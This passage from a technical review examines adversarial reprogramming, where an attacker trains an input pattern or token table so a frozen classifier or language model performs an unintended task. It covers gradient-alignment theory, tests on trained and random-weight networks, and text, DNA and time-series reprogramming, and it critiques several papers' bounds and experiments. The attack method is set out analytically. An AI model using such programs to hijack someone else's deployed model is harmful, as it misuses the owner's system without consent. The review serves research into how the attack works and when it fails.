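which is 2/5 = 0.4 in the example. Under the straight-line approximation, r is the share of the gain from separate targeted attacks that remains when all the pictures have to use one pattern. The predicted drop in the loss is r multiplied by the average size of the individual gradients.

They also claim that r reaches 1 whenever the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), and that high-dimensional inputs therefore favour alignment. But r equals 1 only when no two gradients have opposite signs at any pixel. Their example, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), meets this condition. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal, but their average is (1, 0), with an L1 norm of 1, while each has a norm of 2, so r = 0.5. Random gradients in a large space are nearly orthogonal but disagree in sign at about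 half the pixels, and for n of them r is about 1/√n. More pixels can still increase the L1 norm, because the sum has more terms.

### Fourteen tasks

Zheng and colleagues then ran 14 reprogramming tasks, using AlexNet, the more recent EfficientNet, and a small network with four convolutional layers. Their data included HCL2000, a collection of handwritten Chinese characters from which they took the ten digits. They trained each program on 5,000 pictures and tested it on 1,000 others. For the ImageNet models, they kept only the scores for the first ten classes, so none of the other 990 could be the predicted class.

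The table gives the results for AlexNet and the small network, with r as a percentage at the start and end of the program's training.

| Original task | Attacker's task | Victim model | Accuracy (%) | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 97.2 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet | MNIST | AlexNet | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
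| MNIST | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | Small network | 45.3 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | AlexNet | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | Small network | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |

EfficientNet trained on ImageNet reached 98.1% accuracy on the Chinese digits and 90.6% on MNIST. Networks with random weights reached between 9% and 29% on four tasks.

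Among the trained networks, the one that reads Chinese digits was the hardest to reprogram for Arabic ones, although the researchers had expected it to be easy because both tasks involve recognising handwritten digits. AlexNet was also far better at reading Chinese digits after training on photographs than after training on MNIST, so similarity between the tasks didn't help. This fits Elsayed and colleagues' earlier finding that their networks could classify scrambled digits.

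Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works best when the victim model has learned a complicated function and the attacker's task is simple. They think a large network trained on a small, easy dataset still computes a simple function, because many of its layers end up doing nearly the same thing. AlexNet's results are consistent with this, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how complicated any network's function was.

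The blank borders could also explain the failures. The digit pictures are much smaller than the 224-pixel input, and the researchers describe padding small pictures with zeros. If they padded the training digits too, the digit networks were trained with only zeros in the region where the program goes, whereas ImageNet photographs fill the whole input. Reprogramming digit networks trained on enlarged digits would test this.

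### Frame size

The straight-line model also predicts that larger frames work better. Zheng and colleagues varied the width of the area the program could use, and accuracy rose with width in all four comparisons.

| Attacker's task | ImageNet model | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese digits | AlexNet | 88.4 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 89.9 | 96.0 | 98.1 |
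| MNIST | AlexNet | 76.5 | 84.6 | 90.1 |
| MNIST | EfficientNet | 70.6 | 84.0 | 90.6 |

For MNIST, the largest frame has 148,176 adjustable values, about 15 times as many as the smallest, which has 9,936. Using the larger frame added 14 to 20 points, but under 9 points on the Chinese digits. The researchers conclude that frame size matters much less than alignment.

### Explaining success and predicting it

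At the end of training, r had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy across the 14 tasks. At the start, the correlation wasn't statistically significant, mainly because of the two tasks that went from Chinese digits to MNIST. These had by far the highest initial alignment, about 92%, yet both failed. Without them, the published figures give an initial correlation of about 0.87, but they are the two tasks an attacker would most want a warning about.

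Englert and Lazić object that the correlation after training is unsurprising, and that it's unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. An attacker who has finished training can measure the accuracy directly.

Some of the correlation after training may be a result of the program working rather than the reason it works. When the reprogrammed model classifies a picture correctly with high confidence, that picture's gradient is close to zero. If 100 pictures have gradients of similar size pointing in unrelated directions, r is about 0.1. If the program already works for 90 of them and only the other ten still have sizeable gradients, r is about 0.32, although those ten gradients are no better aligned than before.

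The frame-size experiments also include a small counterexample. When EfficientNet's frame for the Chinese digits grew from 64 to 128 pixels, final alignment fell from 17.8% to 14.5%, but accuracy rose by 6 points.

### What the straight line leaves out

Elsayed and colleagues' argument requires a nonlinear interaction between the program and the picture. Zheng and colleagues' model is a linear approximation, but it doesn't strictly contradict that argument. It is linear in the program, but each picture has its own gradient, and the gradients can differ in ways that only a nonlinear network allows, so the model can include some of the interaction.

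In the toy network, the gradient gives the right program but greatly overestimates the improvement. Suppose the attacker wants −x, measures the loss as the squared error, and starts at p = 0, where the network returns 0 for every input. The gradient of the loss with respect to p is 20|x|, which is positive for every input except 0, so r = 1 and the predicted best program is p = −1, which is correct. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the loss starts at 1/3 and cannot go below 0, but the predicted drop is 10.

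If the attacker starts at p = 1 instead, the network returns x. A small change in p adds the same amount to the first neuron that it subtracts at the end, and the second neuron stays at 0, so the gradient is zero for every input. The straight-line model therefore predicts that no program can help, even though p = −1 solves the task perfectly.

In practice, adversarial programs don't depend on a single linear approximation of the network. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm makes 10,000 updates, each of which recomputes the gradient and moves each pixel value by 0.005. A pixel needs 200 updates in the same direction to go from mid-grey to full brightness, and the network's response can change a lot along the way.

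The two failures with 92% alignment point to another problem. The loss can fall without the network getting better at separating the digits. Suppose that, with a blank frame, a network is almost certain that every picture shows a 7, so the loss is very high for the other nine digits. A program could bring the loss down to about 2.3 by making all ten classes equally likely, and accuracy would still be 10%. This is the uniform shift that a linear model allows. Nearly every picture's gradient would contain the same push away from 7, so alignment would be high at the start.

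That is probably what happened in the failed tasks, given how few classes the networks used before training. For the same reason, Zheng and colleagues didn't expect the initial gradients to be informative. The predicted drop depends on both r and the size of the individual gradients, but of these they measured only r, so small gradients could also explain the two failures.

### Kernels and the second direction

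*Model Reprogramming Demystified* (Chung, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a different linear approximation, which keeps the pictures separate instead of averaging them. It is based on the neural tangent kernel, which gives each pair of inputs a number showing how strongly a training step on one would change the output for the other. That number is the dot product of the output's gradients at the two inputs, taken with respect to the trainable values. In reprogramming, the trainable values are those in the input transformation and, if it's trainable, the label mapping.

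Suppose that two training pictures have kernel values of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other:

K = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

Each eigenvalue λ of this table measures how easily training can move the outputs in a particular combination. The eigenvalue is 1.9 for moving both outputs in the same direction and 0.1 for moving them apart. The regularization strength σ limits how far training goes, leaving a fraction σ/(σ + λ) of each combination unlearned. At σ = 0.1, that is 5% for moving the outputs in the same direction and 50% for moving them apart.

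In a linear model with a fixed program, the gradient with respect to the program is the same for every picture, so all the entries of K are equal. With two pictures and entries of 1, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue means that training the program cannot change the difference between the two outputs. This restates Elsayed and colleagues' argument in terms of kernels.

Chung and colleagues prove that the training loss is at most

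(1/N) · σ/(σ + λ_min) · ‖Y‖²

where N is the number of training pictures, Y contains the correct answers as numbers, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. Their matching lower bound is wrong as printed. With one picture and λ = σ, the model learns half the answer and the loss is a quarter of its square, but the bound puts it at no less than half. The rest of the argument needs only the upper bound.

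Chung and colleagues then connect λ_min for the reprogrammed model to the smallest eigenvalue of the victim model's own kernel on its original data. Under certain assumptions, if the victim model fits its original task well, the loss on the attacker's task is guaranteed to be low. This would explain why better victim models are often easier to reprogram. They acknowledge that the assumption about the input transformation can't be checked in practice. In tests, the assumption about the label mapping held roughly for VGG and ResNet networks, but not for plain convolutional networks.

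The guarantee for the input side is also uninformative for a fixed frame. It is a lower bound on λ_min, and one of the factors in it is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how the program enters each training picture. A fixed frame enters every picture in the same way, so this eigenvalue is zero when there are two or more pictures. The bound is then zero, and λ_min is at least zero for every kernel.

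The experiments give little support for the case of a fixed frame either. Chung and colleagues trained networks on ten ImageNet classes and reprogrammed them to sort CIFAR-10 photographs, with a trained matrix as the label mapping. Accuracy was between 38% and 48% when the input transformation was a full trained layer, but only between 7% and 16% when it was a frame with 1,344 values. Guessing would give 10%. As they made the VGG networks deeper, the loss with the frame fell from 18.4 to 5.9, in line with the theory, but accuracy never rose above about 14%.

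### Counting the answers a program can reach

The 2026 analysis of learnability by Ye and colleagues counts the sets of victim labels that an added pattern can produce, without linearizing anything. It does this by dividing up the space of possible programs. As the attacker gradually changes the pattern, a picture's label changes only when one class's score overtakes another's. These crossing points divide the space into regions, and within a region every picture keeps its label. A ReLU network also has boundaries where a neuron turns on or off, and the toy network's function changes when the pattern crosses one of them.

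The number of regions determines how many examples the attacker needs to be sure of finding nearly the best program. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers and a program with p values, the number grows roughly as

(p(L + 1) + d) / ε²

where d measures the flexibility of the label mapping and ε is the permitted gap from the best accuracy. This is a worst-case figure. For the 148,176-value MNIST frame and a gap of 5 percentage points, p/ε² alone is about 59 million, whereas Zheng and colleagues' programs reached 90% after training on 5,000 digits. The formula also says nothing about whether the best program is any good.

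Making the attacker's inputs resemble the original ones can help the victim model distinguish inputs that need different answers, but Ye and colleagues show that this resemblance isn't necessary. Their result fits the finding that tasks similar to the model's original task have no particular advantage.

One test of the theory used frozen networks that had learned to read upright MNIST digits and returned only the predicted digit. The attacker's task was to decide whether a digit turned by 90 degrees was odd or even. The input transformation could rotate the picture by any multiple of 90 degrees, and the label mapping could assign each of the ten digits to "odd" or "even". With both available, the error was below 1% after 50 examples. When the rotation was fixed or the mapping could only split the digits at a single threshold, the error was still between 33% and 44% after 3,200 examples.

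The experiment separates the two causes of failure cleanly, but it's an easy case. The best transformation rotates the digits upright, which makes them resemble the original data, and a rotation isn't a fixed added pattern. The victim network's training was still essential, because the same rotations and label mappings gave errors of 44% and 51% on networks with random weights.

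## Trained and untrained networks compared

A reprogrammed ImageNet classifier might read digits by using what it learned from photographs, or the attacker might only need a large nonlinear function, trained or not. Several research groups tested this on untrained networks, freezing the random initial weights and training only the program.

### Early experiments with random weights

Elsayed and colleagues repeated their digit experiment on the same six architectures with random weights. The table gives the accuracy on the MNIST test digits and the number of images they used to train each program, counting repeats.

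| Network with random weights | Accuracy (%) | Training images (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50 | 93.25 | 12 |
| Inception V3 | 45.39 | 20 |
| Inception V4 | 18.61 | 20 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.56 | 4.8 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 11.35 | 12 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 10.32 | 4.8 |

The trained versions had all reached about 95% or more, so the researchers concluded that a network's original task is important for reprogramming. This surprised them, because other researchers had already shown that random networks have a rich structure and had even used them to generate images. They suggested that the random weights might be badly scaled. They also couldn't tell whether no good program existed for the random networks or the optimizer had failed to find one.

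The training budgets explain at most some of the low scores. The programs for the trained networks were each trained on 24 million images, five times as many as the programs for the two deepest untrained ResNets. But the program for the untrained Inception V4 was trained on 20 million images and still scored below 19%. The exception is ResNet V2 50, whose 93.25% shows that a program can make at least one large untrained network classify digits fairly well.

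Zheng and colleagues found no such exception. Their untrained AlexNet reached 20.5% on MNIST and 28.7% on handwritten Chinese digits, and their untrained EfficientNet reached 11.8% and 9.0%. Before they trained the program, both networks had scored 11.8% and 9.0%. Most likely, both untrained networks gave every picture the same label at first, and the program did not change this for EfficientNet.

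Training on unsuitable data was hardly better than no training. AlexNet scored 21.8% on MNIST after training on Chinese digits, about one percentage point more than with random weights.

### Random text classifiers

Neekhara and colleagues ran the same comparison on text, with access to the random weights. Each network in the table has the vocabulary and number of classes needed for the task in the second column, but never trained on that task. The numbers in brackets show how many percentage points the untrained network scored below the trained one.

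| Attacker's task | Network built for | LSTM | Bi-LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 5 languages | Questions | 44.33 (52.7) | 63.14 (36.5) | 93.06 (6.2) |
| Questions | Surnames, 18 languages | 28.23 (67.0) | 80.01 (17.1) | 33.45 (64.2) |
| Arabic tweets | Questions | 50.00 (37.5) | 70.00 (13.5) | 76.25 (11.0) |
| Arabic tweets | Surnames, 18 languages | 51.50 (33.3) | 69.25 (15.0) | 60.00 (26.5) |
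| Arabic tweets | Film reviews | 50.50 (37.8) | 84.00 (2.8) | 84.25 (2.8) |

The untrained networks were less accurate in all 15 cases, by 28 points on average. Neekhara and colleagues took this as further evidence that the program uses what the victim model has learned, although they repeated the caveat about badly scaled weights.

The last row is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The untrained Bi-LSTM and CNN built for film reviews were each only 2.75 points behind the trained versions, a difference of 11 of the 400 test tweets that could easily be due to chance. The untrained networks also beat the small one-layer CNN by more than 9 points, although Neekhara and colleagues had taken such a lead as a sign that the program uses learned features.

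Vocabulary size may explain the pattern. On the tweets, the untrained CNN's accuracy rose from 60% with a vocabulary of 90 characters to 76% with 1,205 words and 84% with 10,000 words. A larger vocabulary provides more random embeddings to use as replacements. It also makes the table of replacements bigger, so the program can do more of the computation itself. The number of classes may matter too. The film review network has only two, so the program doesn't have to keep tweets out of classes that don't correspond to any tweet label.

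The untrained LSTM did no better than chance on the tweets in any of the three versions. This may be because it uses only the output after the last position. A randomly initialized LSTM typically keeps about half of its memory at each step, so after ten steps only about a thousandth of an early signal remains. A Bi-LSTM also uses the output at the first position, where its backward half has just processed the beginning of the text.

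### A program for a random network

Englert and Lazić questioned the importance of training in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, with a new experiment and their proof that a program can quieten a random network's unhelpful neurons. The network in the proof has one layer of k ReLU neurons and d input values:

N(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x)

The weights wⱼ are random draws from a normal distribution, and each aⱼ is randomly +1/√k or −1/√k. The network's answer is the sign of N(x).

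The attacker's task is to distinguish noisy copies of a pattern φ from noisy copies of its opposite, −φ. Every value in φ has the same magnitude, and the noise flips the sign of each value independently with probability 1/2 − τ. With τ = 0.1, about 60% of the values in an input match its class pattern. Englert and Lazić chose this task because most MNIST pixels are also close to fully black or fully white.

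Neuron j is helpful if aⱼ(wⱼ · φ) is positive. The program p adds the constant wⱼ · p to neuron j's input, and the attacker chooses p to lower only the unhelpful neurons' inputs.

A network with three neurons shows how this works:

N(x) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₃)

Suppose the attacker wants (1, 1, 1) to give a positive answer and (−1, −1, −1) a negative one. Without a program, the network returns 1 − 0 − 2 = −1 for the first input and 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 for the second, so it can't distinguish them. The problem is the third neuron, which responds to the positive class but lowers the score. The program (0, 0, −2) keeps that neuron's input below zero in both cases, so the network returns 1 and −1.

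In a random network, every input value affects all k neurons, so the attacker has to solve for all of them at once. If k is at most d, the number of input values, random weights almost certainly allow an exact solution.

### What the theorem covers

Under this condition, Englert and Lazić prove that the expected accuracy, averaged over random weights and inputs, gets as close to 100% as the attacker likes when d is large enough. The task can't change too fast as the network grows, however. If k grows like √d, for example, the length of the inputs must grow more slowly than d^0.75, and 1/τ, which measures the noise, more slowly than d^0.25. They prove a similar result for two classes that form round, normally distributed clouds.

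With the constants in the proof and τ = 0.1, the theorem requires roughly 300,000 neurons to guarantee 90% accuracy. It also requires at least as many input values, about twice the number in a 224×224 colour image. Smaller networks may well work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The tasks are also easy. With 784 values and τ = 0.1, counting how many values match the pattern φ would separate the classes almost perfectly, without a network. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, tasks with more than two classes, or programs confined to a frame. It also only shows that a good program exists. The attacker constructs it from the weights and φ, but in practice they would have to find one by gradient descent on examples.

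### Normalizing an untrained network

The experiment follows up on the suspicion about badly scaled weights. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which keep the network's internal signals at a steady size. During training, such a layer keeps running averages of the mean and variance of the values passing through it. After training, it uses these averages to shift and rescale each new signal.

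An untrained network has no stored statistics, so the standard software sets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1. These values leave the signal unchanged, as if the normalization layers weren't there, and small errors in scale can then build up. If each of 50 layers shrank the signal by 20%, only about 0.001% of it would be left, and the network's output would hardly depend on its input.

Englert and Lazić gave the layers sensible statistics without training any weights. They passed 50 images of random pixels through the untrained network as one batch, recorded the mean and variance of each layer's input, and then froze everything. Random pixels contain no information about digits or photographs, so this step only corrects the scale of the signals.

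They then trained programs to read MNIST digits, mapping the ten digits to the first ten of 1,000 classes. They tried two ways of combining the digit with the program. In one, they placed the digit in the middle of the program, as in the 2018 attack. In the other, they enlarged the digit I to the size of the program P and blended the two:

v · I + (1 − v) · P

Here v is the weight of the digit. When v is about 0.046, the digit is only faintly visible. The table gives the average accuracy over five sets of random weights. The digit takes up about a tenth of the frame's width, close to the 2018 proportions.

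| Untrained network | Digit in a frame (%) | Digit blended in, v ≈ 0.046 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B0 | 88.5 | 91.8 |
| ResNet 50 | 67.2 | 91.1 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| Inception V3 | 77.3 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 77.1 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 33.6 | 72.0 |

With the framed digit, ResNet V2 101 reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with 17.56% in the 2018 experiment. Inception V3 also improved a lot, but ResNet V2 50 did worse than its earlier 93.25%. Blending helped every network. With larger values of v, EfficientNet reached 95%, about the same as some of the trained networks that Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed.

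The remaining gap to trained networks may be partly due to limited training and tuning of the programs. Englert and Lazić trained each program on 1.2 million images, a twentieth of what Elsayed and colleagues used for the trained networks, and didn't try other optimizers or learning rates. The results also varied between sets of random weights. In some settings, a few runs failed completely while the others succeeded, and Englert and Lazić couldn't explain why.

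MNIST is an easy test, however. The results at v ≈ 0.046 are no better than a plain linear classifier's, so they show that an untrained network can be reprogrammed but not that the network adds anything useful. The blended programs did worse on harder images of the same size, scoring 70% to 77% on clothing and 43% to 76% on handwritten Japanese characters.

Batch normalization is a plausible explanation for the earlier failures, but the evidence is indirect. Englert and Lazić don't report any runs with the default statistics, and their experiments also differed from the earlier ones in software, training settings and, for the best results, the way of adding the digit. Batch normalization also can't explain the poor results of AlexNet and the text networks, since the standard AlexNet and the usual versions of the text networks have no batch normalization layers.

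### When training removes the option

In their second proof, Englert and Lazić show that long training can block reprogramming in the same kind of one-layer network if the training data is orthogonally separable. This means that two examples from the same class always have a positive dot product, and two from different classes always have a dot product of zero or less. For example, the points (2, 1) and (1, 2) could be in one class and (−1, −1) in the other.

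Suppose training continues forever in infinitely small steps, with one of two common losses and mild conditions on the starting weights. The neurons that don't become negligible then point in just two directions, v₊ if aⱼ is positive and v₋ if it is negative, and the network's answer is the sign of

ReLU(v₊ · x) − ReLU(v₋ · x)

In one dimension, with v₊ = 1 and v₋ = −1, the output with any program is

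ReLU(x + c₁) − ReLU(−x + c₂)

where the program sets c₁ and c₂. As x increases, the first part can only rise or stay level, and the part being subtracted can only fall or stay level. The output therefore never decreases, and no program can make the network answer "positive" for small x and "negative" for large x.

In higher dimensions, a program still only adds a constant to each of the two ReLU inputs. If it adds at least as much to the second as to the first, the answer can be positive only when v₊ · x is greater than v₋ · x. When the attacker's task points the wrong way, this rarely happens for inputs that should be positive, so the network gets most of that class wrong. Adding more to the first input instead moves the errors to the other class. Englert and Lazić show that no program can be more accurate than

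1/2 + 1/2 · exp(−2dτ² cos² α)

where α is the angle between v₊ − v₋ and the pattern φ. With 784 input values, τ = 0.1 and cos α = −0.5, the limit is about 51%.

The limit depends heavily on this angle. A random pattern in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any given direction, so cos² α is typically about 1/d. The exponent is then about −2τ², which puts the limit at 99% when τ = 0.1. The theorem therefore predicts failure for tasks that clearly oppose the original one, but barely constrains unrelated tasks. It also assumes that the attacker fixes the label mapping in advance. An attacker who sees that the task opposes the original one can swap the two labels, and the limit no longer applies.

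### Between random weights and endless training

The two proofs show that a network doesn't always need training to be reprogrammed, and that training doesn't always help. They don't show that untrained networks are generally easier to reprogram, because each covers an extreme case of a small network. Classifiers used in practice fall between these extremes, with many layers, limited training and data that are much harder to separate.

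The experiment with six realistic architectures gives some support to the result for random networks, but Englert and Lazić didn't test the result about long training on any realistic network, and they list this as future work. The similar-looking failure of networks trained on Chinese digits doesn't test it either, because Zheng and colleagues trained those networks for only ten passes through the data, and the blank borders in the pictures could have caused the failure.

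Englert and Lazić suggest that longer training could serve as a defence. So far, the practical evidence suggests the opposite for models trained on varied photographs. The ImageNet classifiers that Elsayed and colleagues attacked had trained on more than a million pictures, but they were easier to reprogram than nearly all of the same networks with random weights.

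## Using a model on a different kind of data

An attacker can also use a victim model on a kind of data it was not built for, as long as the input transformation converts the data into a format the model accepts. For example, the transformation can turn a film review into an image or a heartbeat recording into audio. Because it does more than put a frame around the input, it is harder to tell how much of the task the victim model solves.

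### Text as a picture

*Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, by Neekhara and Hussain, shows how to make ImageNet classifiers classify text and DNA sequences. The adversarial program is a table with one small colour patch for each token in the attacker's vocabulary. To classify a text, the attacker arranges its tokens' patches in order in a picture 384 pixels wide and high. With 16-pixel patches, the picture holds 24 × 24 = 576 tokens, and each patch has 768 trainable values. Shorter sequences get larger patches, so 60 letters of DNA go in an 8 × 8 grid of 48-pixel patches.

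Pixels can take any value, so the attacker trains the patches with ordinary gradients and doesn't need the blended words that reprogramming text classifiers required. Each token gets the same patch regardless of its neighbours, so the program can't detect phrases. If the task requires detecting them, the victim model has to do it.

Each answer corresponds to ten ImageNet classes, and its score is the highest of their scores. Once the program is trained, this method needs only the model's top label, unlike the averaging that Tsai and colleagues used.

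The victim models were three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A vision transformer is the same type of network as most language models, and it processes patches of a picture much as they process tokens. Two of the six tasks used DNA. One, called splice, was to find the boundaries between two kinds of gene segment, and the other was to decide whether a stretch of DNA wraps around a protein called H3.

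The table gives percentage accuracy for ResNet 50 with its ImageNet weights and with random weights. The last two columns are for the best small network trained directly on the task and the best classifier that only counts words or short runs of words (letters, for DNA).

| Task (classes) | ResNet 50, trained | ResNet 50, random | Small network | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (2) | 93.29 | 68.50 | 95.94 | 92.93 |
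| Film reviews (2) | 85.60 | 81.08 | 90.02 | 88.52 |
| News topics (4) | 89.88 | 82.37 | 92.09 | 90.92 |
| Encyclopedia topics (14) | 96.31 | 30.12 | 98.09 | 97.16 |
| DNA, splice (3) | 94.48 | 48.57 | 93.26 | 72.24 |
| DNA, H3 (2) | 78.16 | 73.00 | 86.84 | 78.89 |

Training improved ResNet 50's score on every task, by between 5 and 66 points. But the trained network beat simple counting on only two of the six tasks, and on one of those, Yelp reviews, it led by less than half a point. Most reviews and news stories contain words that reveal the answer, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the victim model does anything difficult.

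The splice result is much better evidence. The order of the letters matters in that task, and the program can't take order into account, yet ResNet 50 scored 22 points higher than counting. It also classified more of the 490 test sequences correctly than the small network did, but only six more.

The vision transformer shows the same split. On reviews and topics, it did about as well with random weights as with trained ones, and an untrained one had the highest accuracy of any victim model on film reviews. Its first layer converts each patch into an embedding, so the attacker is in effect training word embeddings, which may be enough for a task that depends on keywords. On the DNA tasks, the trained version was clearly better, with accuracies of 95.31% on splice and 82.57% on H3.

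The attack also works when the victim model has fewer labels than the attacker needs. With only three ImageNet scores and a trained matrix to convert them into 14 encyclopedia topics, it reached 96.34% accuracy on the vision transformer and 83.16% on ResNet 50.

### Time series as sound

A time series is a list of measurements taken one after another, such as a heart trace or sensor readings. *Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021) classified time series with small speech models that recognise 35 spoken words from a one-second recording of about 16,000 values. The program places one or more copies of the series in an empty recording and fills the rest with trainable values, a one-dimensional version of the 2018 frame. Each class of time series is assigned the same number of spoken words, chosen at random, and the attacker averages the probabilities of those words to score the class.

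The reprogrammed model beat the best published accuracy on 13 of 30 public datasets and tied it on six. Its accuracy averaged 89.4%, compared with 88.0% for the best published results. This is a demanding comparison because those results come from different methods on different datasets.

The comparison with fine-tuning is much less convincing. The fine-tuned speech model averaged 57.6%, but it scored 9.5% on one seven-class task, below the 14.3% expected from guessing, and stayed close to 50% on several two-class tasks, so its training had probably failed. It also received each series once, padded with zeros, while the researchers tuned the number of copies for the reprogrammed model. The main results don't include a speech model with random weights, so they don't reveal how much the training on speech contributed.

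### A bound based on matching outputs

Yang and colleagues also tried to explain theoretically when reprogramming works. Their loss for one input is the length of the difference between the model's list of K probabilities and the correct answer, written as a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. It can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. Their theorem is

average loss on the attacker's task ≤ ε_S + 2√K · W₁(μ_T, μ_S)

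Here ε_S is the victim model's average loss on its original task, μ_S is the distribution of its raw scores on the original data, and μ_T is the distribution of its raw scores on the reprogrammed inputs. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to form the other. So reprogramming should work well if the victim model is good at its original task and its raw scores on the reprogrammed inputs are distributed like its scores on the original data.

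The theorem compares outputs after the program has been added, so the attacker's raw data don't have to resemble speech. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that similar tasks had no advantage, and with the networks that classified scrambled digits.

But matching distributions don't guarantee correct answers. Suppose a speech model recognises "yes" and "no" perfectly, and the attacker uses "yes" to mean a normal heartbeat and "no" to mean an abnormal one. Half the recordings contain "yes", and half the heartbeats are normal. If the reprogrammed model returns "no" for every normal heartbeat and "yes" for every abnormal one, with the same scores as for speech, the two distributions are identical. Both terms on the right are then zero, although every answer is wrong. The theorem assumes that the attacker uses the best available program, but this doesn't help if no program changes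 these answers.

The mistake is in a lemma about independently drawing one input from each of two collections. According to the lemma, the model's outputs for the two inputs differ on average by at most 2√K · W₁. If both collections are the same set of recordings, W₁ is zero and so is the bound, but two recordings drawn at random often contain different words and get different outputs.

The bound would also be too loose to use here. With K = 35 and the measured average distance of 1.83, the right-hand side is about 22, far above the largest possible loss. The researchers report that the distance and the loss fell together while they trained a program on one dataset, and that the better of their two speech models had the smaller distance. This suggests a link, but the distance could shrink as a side effect, because training pushes the model towards confident answers and a speech model usually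 gives confident answers to speech.

### Forecasting with a language model

In *Time-LLM*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) used reprogramming to make a language model continue a series of numbers. Their victim model was Llama-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and they kept it frozen.

The method first rescales the series and cuts it into patches, usually overlapping. For example, 512 readings in patches of 16, starting every 8 readings, make 64 patches. A trained layer then expresses each patch in terms of "text prototypes", a small set of trained mixtures of the model's own word embeddings:

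Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q comes from the patches, K and V come from the prototypes, and d is the length of each row of Q and K. This is attention, the basic operation of a transformer. Each patch becomes a weighted mixture of prototypes, with the most weight on the ones it matches best. In the paper's illustration, a patch that rises briefly and then falls combines the prototypes "short up" and "steady down".

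The method also puts a prompt in ordinary English before the patches. The prompt describes the dataset, states the task, and lists statistics such as the minimum, maximum and trend. A trained linear layer then converts the language model's outputs for the patches into the forecast.

Jin and colleagues reported that this method beat specialised forecasting models, especially when training data were scarce. But the attention layer before the language model and the linear layer after it already form a small forecasting model on their own, so the result doesn't show what the language model adds.

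### Taking the language model out

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested this on Time-LLM and two related methods. They removed the language model, or replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, and trained the resulting models. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) on the eight datasets from the original paper. The ETT datasets contain hourly (h) or 15-minute (m) readings from electrical equipment.

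| Dataset | Time-LLM, published | Time-LLM, rerun | Language model removed | One transformer block instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.408 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.429 |
| ETTh2 | 0.334 | 0.360 | 0.345 | 0.359 |
| ETTm1 | 0.329 | 0.356 | 0.350 | 0.359 |
| ETTm2 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| Illness | 1.435 | 2.017 | 1.956 | 1.795 |
| Weather | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.226 |
| Traffic | 0.387 | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.416 |
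| Electricity | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.161 |

Across 13 datasets and two error measures, at least one of the three versions without a language model beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons. Simply removing the language model lowered the error in 16 cases, raised it in nine and left it the same in one. So the language model made little difference to the error, but it greatly increased training time. On the weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, and the version without the language model took about two.

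However, the rerun may understate what a well-tuned Time-LLM can do. Tan and colleagues used the original code and settings, but their Time-LLM did worse than the published one on all eight datasets, and its error on the illness data was 41% higher. The published results were better than those of the version without a language model on every dataset except ETTh1. The rerun is still the fairer comparison, because both versions ran under nearly the same conditions.

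Random weights were also tested in CALF, a method built on the older language model GPT-2. Training the language model's weights from scratch usually gave better results than fine-tuning the pretrained ones. When the language model was frozen, which is closer to reprogramming, the pretrained weights beat random ones in 14 of 16 comparisons, by about 3% at most.

### Replies and later evidence

*Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (2025) suggests that the English prompt in these methods contributes little. The study replaced growing shares of the prompt at random. Replacing all of it changed the squared error by less than 2% in seven of eight tests on the hourly ETT data and raised it by 13% in the eighth.

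Other researchers found the language model more useful. *Context-Aware Probabilistic Modeling with LLM for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) presents a forecaster that predicts a range of possible values. The paper tests versions with random weights and with the language model removed or replaced, and concludes that pretrained knowledge helps, particularly when the data include text.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) reply most directly in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*. They argue that earlier studies used too little data, used only some of the model's layers, and tested mostly on data from the same sources as the training data. They trained on 55 datasets at once, using all of GPT-2, and tested on ten of those datasets and seven new ones.

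In their version closest to Time-LLM, which keeps GPT-2 frozen, pretrained weights gave lower error than random weights on all 17 test datasets. But random weights also did worse than using no language model on all 17. The pretrained model had the lowest error on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones, and removing it worked at least as well on the other five. This supports Qiu and colleagues on unfamiliar data, but the result on familiar data is close to even.

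### Three controls for any reprogramming claim

The forecasting dispute shows how to judge whether reprogramming really uses the victim model. Researchers should compare the reprogrammed model with the same program on a victim with random weights, the program alone, and a small model trained directly on the task.

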